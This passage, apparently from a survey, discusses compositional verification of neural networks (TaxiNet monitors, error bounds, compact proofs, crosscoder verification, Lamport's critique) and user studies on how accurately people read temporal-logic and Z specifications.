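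A network can make many mistakes and still satisfy the assumption. If the plane is in the right-hand strip and pointing right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable: the correct one, "right-hand strip, pointing straight", and "centre strip, pointing right". All three make the controller turn left. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract a list of such statements, which they call local specifications. A network that satisfies the whole list also satisfies the assumption. The list is somewhat stricter than necessary, but each entry concerns a single image, whereas the assumption concerns sequences of estimates.

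For the coarsest model, the controller and plane together have 99 states, and the version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates has 7. With 101 strips, these numbers rise to 92,709 and 301. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their assumptions small and understandable. That is plausible for a diagram with 7 states but doubtful for one with 301, and they did not test whether people understand either.

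The other half of the rule, ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, can't feasibly be proved, because a proof would require analysing the whole network and describing mathematically everything that light and weather can do to an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use the assumption as a monitor, which checks the estimates while the plane is moving and aborts if they violate it. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it needs the version of the assumption based on estimates alone, which is stricter than one that also refers to the true position.

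The estimate of how often the monitor would abort is based on error rates from 11,108 images. In the published model, when the plane is in the right-hand strip, the network classifies it as being in the centre strip about 40% of the time. The plane is safe for as long as the monitor lets it continue, but the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer. That probability rises much more slowly for a more accurate network.

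### When each part is right most of the time

The assume-guarantee rule requires each component's specification to hold without exception. The specifications that Palumbo and colleagues matched to stages of a network hold only on most inputs, so their errors can add up when the specifications are combined.

Suppose that a network has ten stages, and that each component specification gives the right result on 99% of the inputs that reach its stage. Out of 1,000 inputs, each specification fails on at most 10. At most 100 inputs therefore meet a failure anywhere, and at least 900 get through all ten stages correctly:

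**P(the whole is right) ≥ 1 − (10 × 0.01) = 0.90**

This bound does not require the failures to be independent. If they were, the combined specification would be right on at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of inputs. If all ten specifications failed on the same inputs, it would be right on at least 99%. The worst case is 90%, when every failure falls on a different input.

The bound assumes that a step is right only if its output exactly matches that of the corresponding stage of the network. Until a step fails, each step then receives the same value as its corresponding stage, so the measured 99% applies. After a failure, later steps may receive unfamiliar values and fail too, but the bound already includes that input as a failure.

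The calculation fails when "right" means only "close enough". For example, step one of the braking program computes the spare distance, and step two outputs "brake" if the result is below 10 metres. Suppose an analyst accepts any spare distance within half a metre of the network's value, and step one always gives 0.4 metres too much. Step one is then right on every input, and so is step two when it receives the network's own value. But when a car has 9.8 metres to spare, the network brakes, while the program computes 10.2 and outputs "wait". Step one's error changes the input to step two, and nobody tested step two on the changed input. In a test made up entirely of such borderline cases, each step would score 100% and the whole program would score 0%.

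A similar failure can occur if engineers test each component on its own set of examples. A component that is right on 99% of those may do much worse on the values it receives from earlier stages. In a control system, each output also affects later inputs, so every time step adds another chance of failure. If that chance is 1% per step, the bound guarantees nothing after 100 steps.

To combine approximate parts, an analyst has to know how much each stage can magnify an error in its input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this rule:

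**error after stage n ≤ Kₙ × (error after stage n − 1) + new error at stage n**

Kₙ is the stage's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Suppose each of ten stages adds a new error of 0.01. If Kₙ is 1 for every stage, the total error is at most 0.1, and if Kₙ is 0.5, it stays below 0.02. If Kₙ is 2, the bound grows to 10.23, which may be too loose to support any conclusion about the whole network, even though each stage is just as accurate.

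### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this difficulty to test explanations. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof and bring the proven accuracy closer to the true accuracy.

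Each of 151 small Transformers was trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most attention.

Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem states that a certain program never returns more than the true accuracy of any network of this type. The calculation is a record of running that program on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

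| Strategy | Operations, roughly | Average proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
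| Also reduce attention to a simple approximation based on size | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

Unexplained dimensions are the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's structure is correct. Gross and colleagues use them to measure how much the explanation leaves open.

The second strategy is shorter because it uses a theorem about this type of Transformer to avoid running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. By the theorem, if the network is right on 50, 12, 12, 30 and on 50, 7, 7, 30, as well as on a few similar inputs, it must also be right on 50, 12, 7, 30. Checking the inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough.

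The shorter strategies make pessimistic assumptions about whatever they don't calculate. A proven accuracy of 70% therefore means that the explanation can't rule out errors in the other 30% of cases, even though the first strategy has already established the network's true accuracy. The two strategies with 70.2% and 34.9% show how much the treatment of worst cases matters. The cruder version finds the worst case of two quantities separately, even when both depend on the same number, so it allows for impossible situations in which that number has two values at once.

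Worst-case assumptions are hardest to avoid with what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The network calculates attention by multiplying several matrices. The strongest pattern in the product, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest is small and looks random, and leaving most of it out of a proof weakens the guarantee only slightly. One could shorten the proof further by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification causes only a small error, but the proof must then allow for the errors combining in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guarantees any useful accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

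Gross and colleagues' results support the claim that understanding a network helps shorten proofs about it. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the proven accuracy was higher for networks that fit the explanation more closely. The results give less support to the converse, that a short proof helps people understand the network. The researchers did learn from one proof that a certain path hardly depends on the last number in the input, but they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Their measure of understanding counts free parameters, and they did not test readers' understanding.

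### Compact proofs since 2024

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to check an explanation of networks that learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two elements. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which they failed did not fit the explanation. A failed proof can therefore indicate that the explanation is wrong for that network, but it could also mean that the proof was too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way of scoring explanations from any source. An explanation scores higher on accuracy when the proven accuracy is closer to the network's true accuracy, and higher on simplicity when the proof is shorter.

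Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which breaks down the activity of many layers into a single shared set of features. The proof uses the rule above to track error from layer to layer. To avoid considering combinations of features that affect the same neuron, it keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature in an ordinary crosscoder accounted for 30% of the total at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart raised this share to 60%, and it still reconstructed the model's activity almost as accurately.

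These parts interact less, so they are easier to combine, but not yet easy enough to allow a proof about the whole model. The error bounds are informative for some individual layers but useless for all the layers together.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. They studied replacement networks, which imitate one layer of a language model using features that people can label. For a chosen set of inputs to a layer of GPT-2, they proved an upper limit on how far the replacement's output can be from the original layer's output. This limit was larger in later layers.

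Joining the layers would require showing that every output a block can produce lies within the set of inputs assumed for the next block. This is the assume-guarantee rule again, with sets of activations as the assumptions. So far the sets are too small, for example by a factor of about five at the sixth layer. Enlarging a block's input set would let it contain the previous block's outputs, but the block's guarantee would then have to cover more inputs and might become weaker.

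Ladner and Althoff also retrained a replacement network with verification in mind, which reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when the input changed slightly. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. But a replacement that is numerically close to the original may still give a reader a different explanation after a harmless rewording.

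### Lamport's case against proving things part by part

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had long doubted that proofs about components make proofs about systems easier. *Composition* (Lamport, 1998) discusses conventional systems whose processes run concurrently, with specifications written by people. Lamport points out that every mathematical proof breaks a result into simpler ones. He objects only to requiring that these divisions follow the system's components, an approach he calls "rather silly" in a comment on the paper.

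His example is a digital clock with one process for the hour and another for the minutes. When 8:59 turns into 9:00, the display briefly reads 8:00 or 9:59, so the two processes have to coordinate. The hour process's specification alone allows the minutes to change in any way, so an engineer can prove little about that process without adding an assumption about the minutes. The minute process likewise needs an assumption about the hour.

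The engineer then has to justify these assumptions. Going back to the detailed specification of both processes would defeat the purpose of separating them. Deriving each assumption from the other process's guarantee saves work but can be circular. For example, a camera network may be accurate as long as the car moves smoothly, and a controller may move the car smoothly as long as the camera network is accurate. Both guarantees would still hold if the car lurched and the camera network misjudged every distance.

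The circular reasoning is valid if both parts of the car meet their specifications at the start and each continues to meet its own at least until the other has failed, because then neither can fail first. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the exact conditions under which such reasoning works. Lamport objects that inventing the assumptions and checking the conditions is extra work, and argues that even in the best case the engineer still carries out all the steps of the direct proof.

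He also offers a rule of thumb that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the detailed specification. He expects the proof for a 1,900-line protocol to be about 1,500 times as long as the proof for a 50-line algorithm. A clever new abstraction rarely shortens a proof by more than a factor of five. Shortening the specification helps most, but a proof cannot reveal errors in details that the specification leaves out.

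Lamport allows two exceptions, and both apply to learned components. The first is that decomposition is worthwhile if it makes the parts small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states. If an assumption with 7 states describes everything that matters between them, checking either component against it involves at most 7,000 states. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* also describes reasoning about components as useful in substantial verification problems.

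The second exception is a component that engineers want to use in several systems. In 1997, Lamport thought that formal reasoning about such components was unlikely to matter in practice for another 15 years. A related need arises whenever engineers retrain a neural network. The proof about TaxiNet's controller does not depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid for every new version, and engineers have to repeat only the check on the assumption.

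Both replies depend on a simple interface. In the coarsest model, only nine different messages can pass between TaxiNet and its controller. GPT-2 passes 768 numbers from one block to the next for every word or word fragment. This difference probably helps explain why checking components separately has worked better for a network inside a larger system than for the layers inside a network. Lamport's objection is strongest where the assumption about a part is nearly as complicated as the part itself.

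### Proofs for machines and arguments for people

A computer can completely check the longest proof by Gross and colleagues, but the proof's 140 trillion operations don't show how the network finds the largest number. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes the same objection to an earlier account of a network that adds numbers, because that account described one part of the network by listing its output for every input. Conversely, the statement "the network attends to the largest number and copies it" is easy to follow, but it doesn't establish how often the network is right.

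Even the "compact" proofs take millions of operations. A person can read the theorem and the reasons for it but has to trust the machine for the rest, which is reasonable. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to how hard the readable part is to understand.

Lamport describes a similar conflict in *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*. Ordinary mathematical proofs are easy to write but often contain errors. Proof-checking programs almost rule out errors, but they make even correct theorems very hard to prove. He recommends a compromise, a strictly hierarchical proof that people check by hand. Each statement has a proof made of simpler statements, down to obvious steps. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* explains that this structure lets an author add detail without obscuring the larger picture. Naming every fact also shows which facts each step uses.

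In *Composition*, Lamport also recommends a series of intermediate specifications, each differing from the next in only one respect. He considers this a good way to explain a proof, even though it usually lengthens the total work. Decomposition can therefore help a reader without saving the prover any effort. His advice comes from experience with mathematical proofs and conventional software, and these works do not test it on readers.

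For TaxiNet, the top level of such an argument could be two sentences: "The plane is safe as long as the estimates satisfy the assumption. If they violate it, the monitor aborts." A reader who wants to know why a particular estimate is dangerous could look one level down. But people often overlook some of what a specification permits. Here they might assume that the plane reaches the end of the taxiway, although a monitor that aborted every run immediately would also satisfy both sentences.

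## How accurately people read complete temporal-logic specifications

Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the claim that people can read a complete temporal-logic specification and know what it allows, by measuring how often they overlooked something it permitted. The specifications, written in signal temporal logic (STL), limited how a player could move in a simple computer game. The results bear only indirectly on explanations of neural networks, because the specifications did not describe trained networks.

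### Claims of readability without readers

For the first study, Siu and colleagues also checked how other researchers had supported the claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched a database of academic papers for work on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that used the words "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 made this claim. Three of these cited social-science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested whether anyone besides its own authors could interpret the specifications it produced. One search of one database can miss papers, but these results suggest that testing readers was at least unusual.

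Some of the formulas in this literature are hard to interpret even when they are short. Siu and colleagues quote one that a program had learned from data:

**(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)**

Here φ₁ means "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491", φ₂ means "the speed in direction y stays at or above 3.31 from time 473 to 490", and φ₃ means "y is below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491". If φ₁ is true, φ₂ must be true; otherwise, φ₃ must be true. Although the formula is already in three labelled parts and a patient reader could check a trace against it, most readers would still not know what sort of movement it describes.

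### The capture-the-flag experiment

Sixty-two adults completed the first experiment. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and Siu and colleagues also wrote to research groups in formal methods, the field that develops and uses formal specifications. They counted 13 participants as familiar with formal methods and 49 as unfamiliar. They lowered the self-ratings of people who had overestimated their knowledge, for example by mistaking everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

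After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases from a set of 60. A case showed the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
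- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, English text with each proposition on its own line and nested parts indented, and a decision tree, which machine-learning researchers often describe as inherently readable.

Participants answered correctly in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). Participants tended to prefer the text, and several commented that it helped to have the symbols spelled out, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy.

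Half of the specifications were valid, and participants judged most of these correctly. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Both effects were large. Accepting an invalid specification is the more dangerous error in a safety review, because the reader approves a specification that permits a failure.

Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An invented example shows how this goes wrong. A robot starts in column 1, row 1 of a grid with nine columns and three rows. It has to reach column 9, row 1 within 30 steps, without coming within one square of a red player in column 5, row 1. The specification is:

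**F₀₋₃₀(x = 9 ∧ y = 1) ∧ F₀₋₃₀(y = 3)**

The specification requires the robot to reach the goal at some point and to visit row 3 at some point. Most people would picture it climbing to row 3, passing above the red player, and coming down to the goal, which satisfies the specification and wins. But the robot could also satisfy the specification and lose, by visiting row 3 at the start, dropping back to row 2, and passing right next to the red player on its way to the goal.

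Participants were slightly more confident when they were right about a specification than when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to help identify errors. Those who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases, with no significant difference, so asking them to flag the specifications they felt unsure about would not have caught many of their mistakes.

### Asking readers to construct examples

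Hurley and colleagues tested whether working through example movements before answering would help. In a similar game, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from stationary red players. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The operators appeared as words, such as "ALWAYS from time A to time B".

The main analysis excludes four participants who thought aloud while they worked. The rest were in three groups. One group answered without drawing examples. The other two first had to draw examples on the grid: three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

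| Group | Participants | Of these, gave up | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The averages exclude people who gave up, whom Hurley and colleagues identified afterwards from signs such as very short answering times. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant.

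The groups were small, so examples may still be useful. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that scores with examples and feedback could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 16 points better than with no examples, and a 16-point gain would matter in practice. Hurley and colleagues also note that their participants had only one session, whereas much of the evidence for this style of teaching comes from courses lasting a semester or more.

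In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some were off by a single time step, and others ignored whole parts of the specification. People whose paths satisfied the specification were more likely to answer correctly when it was valid, but more likely to answer incorrectly when it was invalid.

This reversal makes sense if people tended to draw winning paths. Someone who draws three permitted winning paths for an invalid specification has understood its constraints well enough to follow them, but hasn't looked for a losing one. Someone else can misread the specification, draw a losing path that it forbids, and still be scored as correct for answering "invalid". One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then check whether the specification would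 stop it.

Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards approval. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. One possible reason is that two of the three groups had to draw three paths to approve a specification but only one to reject it, which would discourage quick approval. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the game and the specifications had also changed.

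### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Random guessing is right a third of the time with three options, as in the first experiment, and half the time with two, as in the second. The average score was about 12 points above chance in the first experiment and 15 points above chance in the second, so the 20-point difference between the averages overstates any improvement in reading.

A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Suppose a reader knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options for the rest. Then:

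**accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n**

An accuracy of 45% with three options gives k = 0.18, and an accuracy of 65% with two options gives k = 0.30. On this model, people knew the answer to fewer than a third of the questions in each study.

The model is too simple for the first experiment because participants who favoured "valid" were not guessing evenly. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50% without reading anything, more than the average participant did. The three options also made the first task stricter. A participant who recognised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, whereas Hurley and colleagues would have marked the same judgement correct.

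The standard deviations are not comparable either. In the first experiment, with 30 questions and a 45% chance of success on each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual figure was 20 points, so participants differed in skill or strategy. With ten questions and a 65% chance of success on each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. Their test was therefore too short to distinguish good readers from lucky ones, which may be one reason why neither education nor familiarity with formal methods predicted scores. Only seven of their participants rated themselves as clearly familiar with formal methods.

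### Misreadings of single formulas

The two STL experiments show that people made mistakes but reveal little about which parts of the formulas caused them. Greenman and colleagues had looked for such causes in LTL, using much shorter formulas. They surveyed students in a university logic course over three years, as well as 29 researchers who had used LTL before. In the first round, students wrote questions for each other, and later rounds reused the questions that had caused the most trouble.

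Participants in the later rounds judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong, but for the trace task it counts only errors that the researchers linked to a specific misunderstanding.

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
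| Judge whether a trace fits a formula | about 12% | about 3% | about 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants in the two formula-reading tasks did much better than those in the STL experiments, but they had all studied the logic, and most of the formulas had only one to three temporal operators. The questions, though, were harder than a random sample, because they came from those that had already caused errors. Participants read formulas better than they wrote them. This difference matters most for prescriptions, because a program writes the description of a network and people only have to read it.

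The same misreadings appeared again and again. In these examples, "Red" and "Green" mean that a light of that colour is on:

| Formula | Common misreading | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Red U Green | Red may stay on forever without Green ever coming on. | Green must come on at some point. |
| Red U Green | Red must go off when Green comes on. | Red may stay on. |
| Red → X X X Red | Whenever Red is on, it is on again three steps later. | If Red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth. |
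| G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red)) | Red blinks forever. | If Red ever comes on, it blinks from then on. It may never come on. |
| F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red) | Red is on at exactly one step. | Red comes on at least once and at some point goes off for good. |

About half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 made the first mistake, as did two of the researchers. The second mistake probably comes from ordinary English. In *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues compare two sentences. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't settle whether the robot then leaves. LTL has a single rule for "until", whereas English readers use context to infer what happens afterwards.

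In the third example, the reader has added an "always" that isn't in the formula. Greenman and colleagues found such mistakes among both students and researchers. Readers make a different error with the fourth formula, where they think of a light that blinks and forget one that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues call this a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that asking readers for one trace that fits the formula and one that doesn't might have prevented it.

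Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about traces and found signs of the same bias as in their own experiment. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except when the last group of students had to recognise that a trace did not fit its formula.

Another error in the surveys concerns how parts of a formula fit together. Several students tried to express "Red is on at exactly one step" by joining two clauses:

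**(¬Red U Red) ∧ F(Red → X G ¬Red)**

The first clause means that Red comes on at some point. The second seems to mean that Red then stays off for good. Greenman and colleagues point out that the two clauses need not refer to the same moment, so Red could come on several times before it finally goes off. The formula is even weaker than their explanation suggests. The "if … then" is true at any step where Red is off, so one such step satisfies the second clause. A light that is off at the first step, comes on at the second and stays on forever therefore satisfies the whole formula.

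### Training, experience and the Z notation

In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues ran experiments on similar questions about Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic to describe a program's state and the operations that change it. Siu and colleagues summarise the results: computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about specifications, and often relied on the shortcuts that people use in everyday language.

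One such shortcut is matching bias, treating a case as relevant because it contains the same words as the rule. Given "if the obstacle is near, the car brakes", a reader may think the rule applies to any braking car, although it does not specify why a car brakes. Such shortcuts were also more common when a specification referred to things in the real world, because people then reasoned about those things rather than about the text. Familiar terms can therefore make a specification easier to understand but also lead readers to add conditions it does not contain.

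Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. In their later paper, Hurley and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to translate their specifications fully into natural language.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested 25 students who were taking a course on Z, with multiple-choice questions about small specifications. Their participants had about two months of training:

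| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| One "if … then" | 83% |
| The same statement, written with "not" and "or" | 82.5% |
| One "if … then" inside another | 66% |
| Operations that leave some cases undefined | 63% |

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that people can understand specifications after modest training and that Vinter's findings do not necessarily hold. Siu and colleagues reply that all the students tested were taking a course on the subject, and that their best result came from a task that only required recognising symbols. The two positions are compatible because the students read single statements well but were less accurate when one condition depended on another.

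The lowest result has a different cause. In most programming languages, a variable keeps its value if an instruction doesn't mention it. In Z, a variable that the specification doesn't mention may change, and Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students read the specification as if it were a program. Some students in the LTL surveys likewise assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula specifies a change. Readers who fill gaps in a specification with sensible assumptions like these can approve one that permits too much.

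### Whether validation is too hard a test

Hurley and colleagues concede that validation is unusually demanding, because readers have to foresee every consequence of a specification. A single losing path among thousands of winning ones makes the specification invalid. A verifier could also have done this job, since a program can check whether blue wins. The researchers chose such a simple goal because they needed each question to have an objectively correct answer. They argue that people who can't validate specifications against even this goal are likely to do worse with vaguer ones, such as "complete the task safely".

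Students and researchers got most of the simpler LTL tasks right, so the experiments don't show that people are unable to read temporal logic. They also don't measure simulatability, which is the easier task of predicting one output. A person who reads a description of a network may only want to know why it braked at a certain moment. This requires following one case through the specification, which neither STL experiment asked participants to do.

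But many claims about readability concern safety, and the harder test is the relevant one for those claims. Siu and colleagues argue that an operator is more likely to review a robot's rules before using it than to compare single runs with a formula. Siu told MIT News that the claim of interpretability may be true in a restricted sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

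No direct replication of either STL experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, but some newer work is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used a system called ASQ-IT to ask about the behaviour of trained agents. It translated their questions into a version of LTL for finite traces and showed them matching clips. Participants could interpret and write such queries. Their success rates were significantly above the study's threshold on every question, although some had trouble with constraints and the relations between agents.

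This is the clearest contrary result, and it involves learned systems. However, the specifications were questions about an agent rather than complete accounts of its behaviour. A person who asks for scenes in which one car overtakes another only has to recognise such scenes, without ruling out everything else the agent might do.

Prasad and colleagues have people judge traces instead of reading formulas. They start with several candidate formulas for an English sentence, for example from a language model. For each pair of candidates, their program finds traces that satisfy one formula and violate the other, and a person says whether each trace fits the sentence. The program drops candidates that conflict with the answers. Participants with almost no knowledge of LTL made a median of 8 judgements when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine. This is a modest effort, but the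 counts don't measure how often people ended up with the right formula.

The method also deals with the weakness in the paths that Hurley's participants drew, because the program finds a revealing case so people don't have to think of one themselves. But it can only reveal differences between the candidates, so an error they all share would go unnoticed.

Other recent papers treat readability as a preference or rule of thumb. *RESTL* (2025) trains a language model to translate English into STL and rewards it for keeping formulas close to the length of a reference answer. Annotators preferred its formulas on style, finding them more concise and readable, but the students in Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer mostly preferred the two longer versions of a Z specification to the shortest one. *Guided by Stars* (2025) limits its STL formulas to five operators and predicates and at most three signals,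 on the grounds that formulas with many variables tend to be hard to interpret in practice.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes checking a formula against its intended meaning as difficult for people without training. It proposes timelines and short explanations that link each part of a formula to part of the English requirement. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions from a language model, then used the findings to improve the descriptions.

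### What the results imply for decomposition

If long specifications are hard to read because they are long, splitting them into shorter ones should help. The STL experiments give this idea little support. Both measured complexity by the number of symbols in a specification and by the depth of its nesting, and neither found a significant effect on accuracy:

| Study | Symbols | Levels of nesting |
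|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 17 to 49 | 2 to 4 |
| Hurley and colleagues | 43 to 97 | 3 to 5 |

But the ranges were narrow, whereas a specification for a real robot, or one that describes most of a network's behaviour, could have thousands of symbols. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors in complex specifications, and think stronger influences may have hidden the effect. Overall accuracy was also so low that it had little room to fall further on the harder specifications. Four of Hurley's participants mentioned nesting as a difficulty, and nested conditions were clearly harder for the students of Z.

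The shortest specifications are more worrying for decomposition because, at seventeen symbols, they are about as long as a single part of a longer specification might be. If people often misjudge specifications of this size, they would also misjudge many of the parts produced by dividing a longer one. How serious this is depends on what the reader has to decide about each part, because a part doesn't have to win the game by itself.

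The indented text format in the first experiment came closest to decomposition. In that style, the earlier braking formula would look like this:

- All of the following are true:
  - Always, from 0 to 4 seconds: the distance is at least 5 metres.
  - Always, from 0 to 3 seconds: if the distance is below 25 metres and the closing speed is above 5 metres per second, then
    - eventually, within 1 second: the brake command is at least 0.5.

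This is easier to look at than the formula, and a reader can see immediately that there are two requirements. But it still permits the car that closes in at exactly 5 metres per second and never brakes. The layout shows how the parts fit together, but the reader has to imagine no fewer cases. The experiment also replaced the symbols with words as well as rearranging the text, so we can't tell what the rearrangement contributed. Nobody compared the same specification in divided and undivided form with everything else held constant.

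Dividing the judgement could help more than dividing the text. In the game, the robot has to reach the goal and avoid the red players, and six of Hurley's participants mentioned both aims in their comments. The invented grid specification becomes valid if its second clause changes:

**F₀₋₃₀(x = 9 ∧ y = 1) ∧ G₀₋₃₀(x < 4 ∨ x > 6 ∨ y = 3)**

The new clause requires the robot to be in row 3 whenever it is in columns 4 to 6. A reader can now check separately that the first clause ensures the robot reaches the goal and that the second keeps it at a safe distance. Adding more clauses with "and" can only remove permitted paths, so it cannot make the robot unsafe again.

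This shortcut works in only one direction. If no single clause keeps the robot safe, several clauses together might still do so, and the reader has to consider them together. A long list of requirements is therefore easiest to validate when each thing the reader cares about corresponds to one requirement. Otherwise, clauses that each sound right can combine into a wrong specification, as happened when students joined two clauses about a red light and the combination permitted a light that never goes off.

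Hurley and colleagues deliberately avoided such a clear correspondence by writing every condition in terms of grid positions, because a condition such as "always, distance from hostile > 2" would have made the task trivial. A designer who wants people to understand a specification would use conditions like that one. The low scores therefore apply to specifications that lack a term for what readers most needed to check. Adding such terms might change the result, but experiments with named concepts would be needed to show by how much.

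## How named intermediate concepts affect understanding

A designer can define the kind of term that Hurley and colleagues' specifications lacked, then use its name in place of the full definition. This seems like an especially helpful way to decompose a specification, since readers don't have to work through the definition each time. Researchers have tested the idea on people reading logic programs, handwritten rule sets and advice about a board game, none of which described a trained neural network.

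### Chunks in memory and the length of a concept

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discussed limits on how many levels of a single quality, such as loudness, people can tell apart and label, and on how many items they can repeat immediately after hearing them. People can stretch the memory limit by recoding items into chunks, which are groups they remember as single units. For example, "NATOBBCUSA" has ten letters but three chunks (NATO, BBC and USA).

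Miller withheld judgement on why the number seven kept turning up, but suspected a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Some later researchers have argued for a smaller number. *George Miller Experiment*, an online teaching page, lists a 2004 paper on expert memory by Gobet and Clarkson, whose title gives the number of chunks as four, or possibly two.

These limits apply only loosely to specifications, because a reader has the text on the page and needs to remember only the intermediate results. Chunks help only people who recognise them, so someone who has never heard of NATO still has to remember four letters.

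A second argument concerns the logical length of a concept. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman asked why people find some concepts harder to learn than others. In the experiments, as Chater describes them in *The logic of human learning* (2000), people learned which pictured "amoebas" belonged to a species. The amoebas differed in two-valued features, such as the size and shape of the nucleus. Feldman measured a species' complexity by the length of the shortest formula that picks out its members, and found that this length predicted how hard the species was to learn.

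Suppose there are three such features, and so eight possible amoebas. The concept "large nucleus" covers four of them, and its formula contains one feature. The concept "large and round, or small and not round" also covers four, but features appear four times in its shortest formula. On Feldman's account, the second concept should be harder to learn.

Chater called the result important but noted that it covers only concepts built from "and", "or" and "not", and asked how far it would generalise. The interpretation of the result is also open to dispute. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories hold that people store examples of a concept rather than look for a short summary.

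Feldman's participants learned concepts from examples, whereas the reader of a specification already has the formula. A formula's length also depends on its vocabulary. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) note that such measures express a concept as a combination of simple perceptual features. People who already had a word for "large and round, or small and not round" could express the concept in one term. For anyone without the word, its definition would still count towards the length.

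### Great-grandparents in eight clauses or three

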